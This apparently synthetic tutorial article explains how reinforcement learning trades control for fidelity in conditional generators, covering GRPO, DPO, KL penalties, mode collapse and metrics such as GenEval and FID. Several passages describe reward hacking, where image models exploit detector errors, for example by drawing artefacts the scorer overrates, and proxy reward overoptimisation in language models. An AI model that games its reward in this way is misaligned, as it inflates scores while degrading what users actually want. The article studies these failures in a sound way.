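# The trade-off between control and fidelity when conditional generators are trained with reinforcement learning

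## Conditional generators and how reinforcement learning changes them

A conditional generator is a machine-learning model that produces an output x to match an input c, called the condition. It represents a probability distribution p(x | c), the probability of x given c, and each use of the model draws one sample from that distribution. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt, a speech synthesiser produces a recording of a voice reading a given sentence, and a traffic simulator produces a path to the point a car should reach. The model represents a distribution because many different outputs would satisfy any one of these conditions. For example, two requests for a red bicycle should give two different bicycles.

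Developers first train a conditional generator on a large collection of examples. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score measures how well each output meets its condition, the model usually gets better at meeting conditions, but its outputs may look less natural, drift from the original training data, or become more alike.

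### Sampling as a sequence of actions

Most current generators build an output in many small steps, and they do it in one of two ways.

An autoregressive model adds one piece at a time. Each piece, or token, comes from a fixed vocabulary, and the model chooses it in light of the condition and all the tokens so far. Language models work like this, and so do some image generators. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA describe one that treats an image as a grid of patches, 16 pixels on a side, and encodes it with a vocabulary of 196,560 visual codes. A square image 1,024 pixels wide has 4,096 such patches. The generator predicts the codes in sequence and a decoder turns them back into pixels. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the single choices:

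p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs a network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Developers train the network by adding noise to real examples and teaching it to predict that noise. Flow models are similar, but their network predicts a velocity, the direction in which a noisy sample should move to become data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) explains that this order arises because natural images carry most of their energy in broad shapes, while noise is equally strong at every scale, so the broad shapes rise above the noise first. Early steps therefore determine a picture's layout, and late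 steps determine its edges and textures.

In reinforcement learning, a policy (here, the generator) makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes a state and takes an action, and it eventually receives a reward. Autoregressive models fit this description directly, since choosing a token is an action. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies it to diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward comes only after the last step.

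Generation is split into steps because the update rule needs the probability of whatever the model did, and nobody can compute that exactly for a finished diffusion image. The probability of a single step is easy to compute, because standard samplers draw the step from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the network's prediction. Flow models need one more adjustment, because their usual sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, which leaves no choices to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds randomness at every step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images.

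### What imitation leaves out

In supervised training, a diffusion model learns from real pictures with captions such as "six flowers in front of an umbrella", and the loss measures how well it predicts noise added to those pictures. For an autoregressive model, the loss measures how well it predicts the next token. Neither loss contains a term that counts flowers. The model never generates a complete picture during this training, so the loss does not directly penalize a tendency to draw five flowers instead of six. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, similarly explains that supervised tuning updates a model token by token, while reinforcement learning scores the complete response and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

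Some conditions are missing from the data. Black and colleagues point out that people rarely caption an image with its file size, so no prompt can reliably request a small file. But a program can measure file size instantly, so they used it as a reward. They also note that training objectives that track the likelihood of the data more strictly often make images look worse.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as having a performance ceiling set by a fixed dataset, and reinforcement learning as a way to explore past it. Reinforcement learning can do this only up to a point, because it can only reward outputs that the model produces. If no sample shows six flowers, for example, training can't reward that result. NVIDIA's researchers began reinforcement learning only once repeated sampling from their generator regularly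 produced good images that matched the prompt. Unlike a fixed dataset, the samples change as the model trains, so an output that was rare at the start can become common and then give way to better ones.

### One update, with numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on this subject, to improve a language model's mathematics. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network, about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected score. GRPO replaces that network with the average score of a group of samples.

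One update goes as follows. The model draws a group of outputs for the same condition. A reward function scores each of them, giving r₁, r₂ and so on. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, which expresses how far the output stands above or below its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model draws four images for the flower prompt, and the reward for each starts at 1 and drops by 1/6 for each extra or missing flower.

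| Image | Flowers drawn | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.00 | +0.17 | +1.41 |
| B | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 0.118. The update changes the network's weights to make the steps that led to image A more probable and the steps that led to image D less probable. Images B and C are both wrong, but they have no effect of their own because their scores are average for this group. Later, when most samples show six flowers, a five-flower image will score below the mean and the update will make such images less probable.

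A clipping rule keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. The algorithm divides the probability of each step under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated the batch, and gives no extra credit for moving this ratio outside a narrow band. In NVIDIA's run, the band was 0.80 to 1.28.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If the four images had scored 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, their advantages would not have changed, so a difference that may only be noise in the scorer can cause as strong an update as a missing flower. NVIDIA's researchers guard against this by discarding any group whose alignment scores span less than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

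The other feature is that every step in generating an image receives the same advantage. If image A also has a plain grey background, the update makes grey backgrounds more likely too. Such accidents should cancel out over many groups, unless plain backgrounds make flowers easier to count. Savani and colleagues object to this uniform credit because it reinforces an early mistake along with the later steps that repair it. They instead credit each step with its own estimated change in reward.

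Real runs are much larger than four images. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs per question. NVIDIA's researchers drew 32 candidates for each of 48 prompts at a time and repeated this 200 times. They used groups of 32 because smaller groups in pilot runs gave noisy averages and often failed to raise the reward. A vision-language model scored each image on alignment with the prompt (weighted 0.7) and technical quality (weighted 0.3), and the reward combined the two scores.

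### Two relatives of policy-gradient training

GRPO, PPO and the method of Black and colleagues are all policy-gradient algorithms. They treat the reward as a black box that takes an output and returns a number, so the reward can be a file size or an object detector's result.

When the reward is a differentiable function, such as a neural network that rates images, the generator can be trained more directly, by calculating how each pixel affects the reward and following the derivatives back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, and maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues' algorithm. Differentiating through all 50 sampling steps could make the gradients explode, and the most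 efficient use of computing time was to differentiate through only the last one. An earlier variant, ReFL, stops at a random late step, predicts the clean image from there and differentiates the reward of that prediction.

Preference pairs offer another route, one that needs no explicit score. The data consist of two outputs for the same condition, x⁺ and x⁻, of which someone preferred x⁺. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, introduced a loss that trains on such pairs directly:

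loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(x⁺ | c)/π_ref(x⁺ | c) − log π(x⁻ | c)/π_ref(x⁻ | c) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the source model (the pre-trained generator before this training), β is a constant and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more probable, compared with the rejected one, than it was under the source model. Lambert does not count DPO as reinforcement learning. By default, DPO learns from pairs of outputs collected beforehand, not from the model's latest outputs.

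The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image cannot be computed directly. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem by using a bound on the loss, which requires only the denoising errors of the trained and reference networks on noised copies of the preferred and rejected images. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) covers a variant called D3PO, which takes its noisy images from the model's own sampling process.

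### Distance from the source model, and reward hacking

All of these methods move the model away from where it started. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(x | c)/π_ref(x | c)] over outputs x drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the source model draws six flowers in one picture out of ten, and training makes it do so every time without changing how probable the six-flower pictures are relative to each other. Each of those pictures becomes ten times as probable, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

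A KL penalty charges the model for this movement. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the coefficient β sets the price: a larger one holds the model closer to the source, a smaller one leaves it freer to pursue the reward. DeepSeekMath used 0.04. In a diffusion model, where each step is a Gaussian of known width, the penalty comes down to the squared distance between what the trained network and the source network predict.

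The KL penalty discourages drift from the source model, whereas clipping limits each update relative to the model that generated the current batch. Because that model changes from batch to batch, many small updates can add up to a large change from the source model. NVIDIA's run used clipping but no explicit KL penalty. The 0.3 weight on image quality was the part of its objective that protected fidelity. The scorer rated each candidate separately, so 32 nearly identical images could all have received the top score.

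Because of that gap between the score and what people want, nearly every reward in this field is a proxy reward, a computable stand-in that rates some outputs correctly and others incorrectly. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy rises while what it was meant to measure falls. Clark and colleagues saw this when they trained an image generator on an aesthetic score with 45 prompts, each the name of an animal. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures.

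Liu and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any gain in reward that reduces image quality or diversity. The narrower definition above is worth keeping because it separates detector errors from other losses. If a detector mistakes red smudges for flowers and the model learns to paint smudges, the model has hacked the reward, and a better detector would fix the problem. If the model draws six real flowers but always in the same vase, the detector has made no mistake. The model has real control over the number of flowers but has lost variety, and even a perfect flower counter would not restore it.

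The trade-off concerns what happens to fidelity as control rises. Fidelity covers the quality of individual outputs, how closely the outputs as a population match a reference distribution, and their diversity, meaning how much outputs for the same condition differ from one another. One can change without the others. For example, a model that comes to produce the same excellent picture of a vase every time has kept its quality but lost its diversity, and the loss can't be detected by evaluating pictures one at a time.

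## Why rewarding control can reduce fidelity

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, a formula for the distribution that a perfectly trained generator would reach. One can use this formula to calculate how much a generator must change to obey its condition, and how much it changes only because the reward is wrong.

### The distribution that training aims at

For a given condition c, write r(x, c) for the control reward, the score for how well output x satisfies c, and J for the penalised objective:

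J(π) = average of r(x, c) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Now take the source model's distribution, multiply the probability of each output by exp(r/β), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z

This is the exponentially tilted distribution. To see why it is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log π* − β log π_ref + β log Z. Put that into J, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

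J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence to π*. A network that cannot represent π* will at best reach the distribution with the smallest such divergence among those it can represent. GARDO, an anchoring method for image models, starts from the same formula.

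For any two outputs, the formula multiplies their odds under the source model by exp(reward gap/β). A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.5 at β = 0.5, by 7.4 at β = 0.1, and by 148 at β = 0.04, the value DeepSeekMath used. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within a group, which makes the effective gap even larger when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### Three apples

Suppose the prompt is "three apples". The source model draws three apples in a natural-looking picture with probability 0.10, three apples with visible artefacts with probability 0.02, and a wrong number with probability 0.88. The reward, an object detector's confidence, is 0 for a wrong number, 0.8 for the natural-looking pictures, and 1.0 for the ones with artefacts, perhaps because hard outlines make apples easier to detect.

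At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.10 · e^1.6 = 0.495 for natural pictures, 0.02 · e^2 = 0.148 for artefacts and 0.88 for wrong counts. Dividing by their sum, 1.523, gives probabilities of 0.325, 0.097 and 0.578. The same arithmetic at other values of β gives this table:

| Target distribution | Average detector reward | Right count | Artefacts among right counts | Right and natural | KL from source (nats) |
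|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.10 | 12% | 17% | 10% | 0 |
| Detector, β = 0.5 | 0.36 | 42% | 23% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Detector, β = 0.2 | 0.79 | 91% | 35% | 59% | 1.71 |
| Detector, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 99.9% | 60% | 40% | 2.58 |
| Detector, β = 0.05 | 0.98 | over 99.9% | 92% | 8% | 3.49 |
| log p(c given x), β = 1 | 0.83 | 100% | 17% | 83% | 2.12 |

As β falls, the detector's reward and the share of pictures with the right count keep rising. But the share a user would accept, those that have the right count and look natural, peaks near β = 0.2 and drops sharply as β falls further.

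The last row uses a different reward, the logarithm of the probability that picture x satisfies the condition. That probability is 1 for three apples and 0 for any other number, so the reward is 0 for three apples and minus infinity otherwise. At β = 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the tilt multiplies pictures with three apples by 1 and all others by 0. This leaves the source model's own distribution over pictures of three apples, with artefacts at their original rate of 17%.

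Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and proves that no other distribution with perfect success lies as close to the source in KL divergence. Any model q that always succeeds satisfies

KL(q ‖ source) = ln(1/0.12) + KL(q ‖ filtered model)

and the last term cannot fall below zero. So perfect control over three apples costs at least ln(1/0.12), or 2.12 nats, whatever the algorithm. Settling for 95% success lowers the minimum to 1.82 nats. If the source drew three apples only once in a thousand attempts, the minimum for perfect control would be 6.9.

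The run at β = 0.1 moved 2.58 nats. About 2.11 of those went into replacing wrong counts with right ones, and the other 0.47 into replacing natural pictures with artefacts. These are two different causes of lost fidelity, and there is a third that the example is too coarse to show:

- Necessary movement is the change that control itself requires. It preserves the proportions among successful outputs, but it can still reduce variety. If the source mostly draws exactly three apples in still lifes, a model that always gets the number right will draw fewer orchards.
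- Exploited reward error is the shift towards outputs that the reward overrates.
- Concentration is a narrowing onto a few successful outputs when many others would have satisfied the condition equally well. It can come from a small β or from imperfect optimisation.

### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility to get a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the tilted distribution has this form. The source model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

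Korbak and colleagues make their argument about language models, but it does not depend on the outputs being text. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model explored every possible output. They consider the objection that people may want only the single best output in conditional tasks such as translation. They reply that a full distribution also represents the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often a poor one.

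The Bayesian reading also distinguishes failures where the posterior is the wrong target from failures where training approximates it badly. In the apples example, the target was wrong even though the optimisation was perfect. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as the finding that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The account also gives little help in choosing β.

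### CTRL: a reward made from labelled data

If log p(c given x) is such a good reward, why not always use it? Nobody knows that probability for a real condition, so it has to come from data. Zhao, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it with a classifier. Their method, CTRL, takes a model that already follows a prompt c and adds a second condition y, such as a file-size range. It maximises

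average of γ · log p(y | x, c) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where γ sets the strength of the new condition. Dividing through by γ shows that 1/γ plays the part of β. The solution is the source distribution multiplied by p(y | x, c) raised to the power γ, and at γ = 1 it is the exact conditional distribution.

For file size, the researchers compressed 10,000 photographs from a public dataset, labelled each with one of four size ranges, and trained a classifier on them. The labelled data needed no prompts because file size depends only on the picture. They then added a small set of new weights to Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each label, starting at zero so that training began from the source model's behaviour, and fine-tuned the model by differentiating the classifier's score through the sampling steps.

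CTRL produced files in the smallest size range, which the source model almost never did. In a harder test that combined file size with an aesthetic score, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on combinations that were rare under the source model. It also scored higher than competing methods on an automatic measure of picture quality and on agreement with the prompt.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier's probabilities are right. In the apple example, a classifier might give natural pictures of three apples a probability of 0.90, artefacts 0.99 and wrong counts 0.10. At γ = 1, only 56% of pictures have three apples, because wrong counts are so common under the source that many remain even with a probability of 0.10. Artefacts make up a harmless 18% of the pictures with three apples. At γ = 10, practically every picture has three apples, but 34% of them are artefacts. Their share grows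 because the classifier's probability for artefacts is 1.1 times its probability for natural pictures, and raising that ratio to the tenth power gives 2.6.

Zhao and colleagues used γ = 10 in both image experiments and report that values from 5 to 20 generally work. They also calibrated the classifiers on held-out photographs, using a correction that makes predictions more or less confident overall. This helps with general overconfidence, but it can't be relied on to correct the scores classifiers give to artefacts that appear only in generated pictures, since the labelled photographs contain none.

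One comparison isolates the other kind of failure, a poor approximation of the target. Reconstruction guidance leaves the source model unchanged and steers each sampling step with a classifier applied to an estimate of the finished picture. For one of the middle file-size ranges, the unguided model produced files of the right size 45% of the time. Guidance lowered this to 14% at strength 5 and to zero at strength 50 because it made the files too large. CTRL doesn't need this estimate because it scores only finished pictures.

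Yang and Fukumizu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, object that CTRL depends on a strong pre-trained model and that its reward neglects the intermediate steps. The formula supports the first objection, because 17% of the apples would be artefacts even with a perfect classifier.

### When the true score turns down

In the apples table, the proxy reward keeps rising while the thing people want rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised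 against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed one curve under reinforcement learning and another under best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores.

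Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy can't explain the downturn on its own. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, selecting on it would partly favor noise, but the gold reward would still rise with the proxy on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must systematically overrate some outputs, as the apple detector does, or its noise must be non-Gaussian or depend on the gold reward.

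In this setup the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and distance. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalised models had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. This fits the formula, because the tilted distribution maximises the proxy reward, including its errors, for a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and Liu and colleagues have since measured the effect of removing the penalty in image models. Distances also can't be compared across methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

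*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit.

The 2022 experiments left open how far a model can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer for an idealised case where true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

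√min(log M, K)

A budget well above log M gives no further gain and makes overoptimisation more likely. Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly, because the achievable gain depends on log M. Increasing M from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. To obtain optimised policies, they selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, which comes close to computing the tilted distribution directly. They leave tests with actual policy training to future work, so optimisation errors do not affect these results.

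### Concentration on a few outputs

A generator can lose variety even when the detector is perfect, as with the six flowers always drawn in the same vase. Dymetman attributes this to a degeneracy in the objective. Without a KL penalty, all fully successful distributions score equally, so the objective does not favour the more varied ones.

In practice, training can narrow the range of pictures a model draws. In a model that stores one adjustable score per picture, plain policy-gradient training raises the score of each correct picture in proportion to how often the model already draws it, because common pictures receive more updates. A correct picture that starts out more common therefore becomes even more common relative to a rarer one, although both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the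 expected-reward objective. The KL term opposes this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. The paper's alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it.

With a divergence penalty weighted by β and perfect optimisation, a yes/no reward leads to the filtered model as β shrinks, which preserves as much of the source's variety as perfect success allows. But a network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and then, when β is small, a candidate with slightly higher success can score best even if it is much further from the source. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate distribution is 93% valid, nearly keeps the source's proportions among the valid outputs, and diverges from the source by 0.44 nats. Another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output and diverges by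 1.22 nats. The second candidate scores higher for any β below about 0.064, because its 0.05 advantage in success is then larger than β times the extra 0.78 nats.

Sometimes the target distribution is itself narrow, so better optimisation wouldn't help. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that a small β and equal rewards, both common choices, tend to specify a target with a single dominant kind of output. When two kinds of output earn equal rewards, the target keeps the source's odds between them. If the source draws 99 bowls of three apples for every orchard with three apples, so does the target. When the rewards differ, a small β can turn a trivial difference into an overwhelming preference for one kind. The paper's remedy slightly adjusts the rewards so that the target gives high probability to every kind of high-quality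 output. This improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

The narrowing is easiest to see in continuous outputs. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyses a source made of bell-shaped clusters, with a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target point. Tilting by this reward keeps each cluster bell-shaped but narrows it and moves it towards the target. A cluster with standard deviation 1 moves halfway to the target at β = 2, and its standard deviation falls to 0.71. At β = 0.2 it moves 91% of the way, and its standard deviation falls to 0.30. This narrowing is part of the control if the condition is an exact point, such as a car's destination, but it removes variety that the condition allowed if anywhere within a metre would do.

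### Charging for distance in other ways

The exponential in the tilted distribution comes from the choice of KL divergence as the penalty. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, replace it with a general f-divergence:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = average of f(π/π_ref) under π_ref

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0, and f(t) = t log t gives back the KL divergence. A family called α-divergences leads to polynomial weights in place of exponential ones. At α = 2, the optimum multiplies the source probability of each output by

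max(0, 1 + (r − b)/β)

where the constant b makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the apple example with β = 0.1, the polynomial gives a weight of 8 to natural pictures, 10 to pictures with artefacts and 0 to pictures with the wrong count. Every generated picture then has three apples, and only 20% have artefacts, compared with 60% under the KL penalty at almost the same success rate. The polynomial still rewards the detector's error, but far less steeply. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the share of pictures with artefacts to half.

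In diffusion models, a KL penalty leads to the same final distribution whether it applies to each denoising step or to the whole sequence of steps. With other divergences, the two penalties generally lead to different final distributions. The polynomial weights are the solution for the whole-sequence penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested polynomial weights on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a model of human preferences as the reward. Judged by that same reward, their preferred network design beat the source model in 68% of comparisons, against 61% for a standard fine-tuning method trained with the same weights. But they set α to 1.0005 and β to 0.0005, which makes the weight (1 + r − b) to the power 2,000. For a reward 0.01 above b, the weight is about 440 million, compared with 485 million for the exponential. The experiment was therefore very close to using an ordinary KL penalty and provides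 little evidence about flatter weights.

Language-model researchers have taken up the same idea to protect diversity. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has focused on the standard KL penalty and overlooked other divergences that could stop models from losing correct answers they could previously find in repeated attempts. Dymetman favours reversing the direction of the divergence and minimising KL(filtered model ‖ π). This divergence becomes large whenever the trained model is unlikely to produce a successful output that the source would have produced, so it penalises a model that always draws the same three apples.

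## How control and fidelity are measured

The apple example used invented probabilities, so we could calculate exactly what share of pictures were both right and natural. In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate that share from samples, and a program or a person has to judge each one. The choice of judge matters, because the same pictures can show a 30-point gain in control under one scoring rule and a 40-point gain under another.

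### Reading the condition back from the output

Researchers measure control by running a tool on each output and comparing its reading with the condition. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls such a tool a readout map. Its examples include a function that returns the length of a text and a count of the cars in an image. When the requested value is continuous, such as a degree of formality, the paper accepts any reading within a chosen margin of that value. Many conditions need a learned tool, such as an object detector for counts and positions, a character recogniser for written words, a speech recogniser for spoken words, or a classifier for sentiment.

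Some scores give partial credit. To score text in a picture, Liu and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn it into the requested text, divide by the length of the requested text, and subtract the result from 1. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPEM scores 0.75. Other scores are pass or fail, so the results depend on the exact rule for passing.

GenEval, a widely used benchmark for text-to-image models, has 553 prompts that test six skills: single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, positions, and giving each of two objects its own colour. A detector finds the objects, and their bounding boxes determine their positions. The official rule accepts at least the requested number of each object, so a picture of two dogs can count as correct for the prompt "a photo of a dog". Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, scored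 the same images under this rule and under a strict one that requires exact numbers. Before training with Flow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.64 under the official rule and 0.51 under the strict one. After training, it scored 0.94 and 0.91.

The detector also makes mistakes. *DynEval* (2026) shows GenEval's detector missing plainly visible objects, and *EPIC* (2026) warns that this ageing pipeline can fail to recognise objects drawn by current high-quality generators. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents one such generator, lists its GenEval results for reference only, citing a substantial gap between the benchmark and human preference. Researchers can estimate a scorer's error rate by comparing its judgements with people's. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negations such as "no hat", 36 annotators labelled 600 generated images, with three labels per image,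 and the researchers compared their detector-based scorer with the majority answer.

### When one tool supplies both the reward and the test

Liu and colleagues used GenEval's scoring program as both the reward and the test, and they removed the test prompts from the training set. Testing on new prompts shows whether a model has merely memorised its training prompts, but it doesn't expose errors in the program's detector, because the detector makes the same errors on those prompts too.

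Suppose a detector accepts every correct picture and 5% of incorrect ones. A source model that draws half its pictures correctly scores 52.5%. Training raises the share of correct pictures to 60%, but also turns half of the remaining failures into the kind the detector wrongly accepts. The score rises to 80%, a gain of 27.5 points when the true gain is 10. A second detector that accepts only 5% of the trained model's failures would give 62%.

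A shared tool can also count a harmless tendency as a failure. Zhang and Liu found that the source model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector assigns to a separate class, "teddy bear". All of these pictures fail, but they all pass if the scorer looks for a teddy bear instead. The model trained with a KL penalty kept drawing toys, while a model trained without the penalty switched to bears that the detector accepts, all in one pale style. This switch counts as better control on GenEval, although many users would have accepted the toy.

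A second test with different tools and prompts can show whether a model's gains extend beyond the detector used in training. Liu and colleagues ran their GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects, relationships and scoring methods. The model's score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 for two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.59 to 0.68 for numbers, so the gains were not specific to one detector.

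### Quality of single outputs

For images, most papers rate quality with learned scores, which come from networks trained to predict human judgements. Liu and colleagues describe the common ones, as does *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). Several start from CLIP or BLIP, networks that learned to relate pictures to text.

| Score | Starting network | What it rates | Depends on the prompt? |
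|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP | Attractiveness | No |
| DeQA | Language model that accepts images | Distortion, damaged texture and other low-level flaws | No |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Human preference, including match with the prompt | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | Which of two images for one prompt people would choose | Yes |

The last column matters for this trade-off because a score that depends on the prompt can rise when control improves, even if the picture itself gets worse. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval's reward with a KL penalty, ImageReward, which depends on the prompt, rose from 0.87 to 1.03, while the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 and DeQA from 4.07 to 4.01. Hong and colleagues also found that several of the scores rated a clean picture above one with visible artefacts barely more often than chance.

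Human ratings are slower and more expensive. Raters usually see two pictures for the same prompt, one from each model, and pick one, which gives a win rate. This avoids the problem of raters using a numeric scale differently. But a rater who sees only one picture from each model can't tell whether a model draws the same picture every time.

Other kinds of output have their own measures. For example, perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model, and simulated traffic is scored on how realistic it looks.

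### Closeness to a distribution

The standard measure of how closely a set of images matches a reference set is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, converts each image into 2,048 numbers called features. The method then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set and calculates the distance between the two:

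FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the reference and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. The Fréchet audio distance applies the same formula to features of sound.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the reference images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 on that feature:

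| Generated images | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Too similar | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Too spread out | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Half exactly 7, half exactly 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Three different faults get the same score. The last set contains only two kinds of image but gets a perfect score because the formula uses only means and covariances.

This weakness also appears with real images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until their feature means and covariances matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise to a human eye, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs held out from the reference set.

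The FID of 58.6 for real photographs is so high partly because the sample was small. In the one-feature example, two samples of 100 drawn from the reference would have means about 0.4 apart by chance, which adds roughly 0.18 to the distance. Because the differences are squared, these chance errors can't cancel, and FID accumulates them over 2,048 features and more than two million distinct covariances. Chen compared sets of real images from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set but 1.99 with 25,000. An FID is therefore hard to interpret without its sample size, and two FIDs are comparable only if their sample sizes match. Preprocessing also affects the score. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that resizing the same images differently can shift FID by several points.

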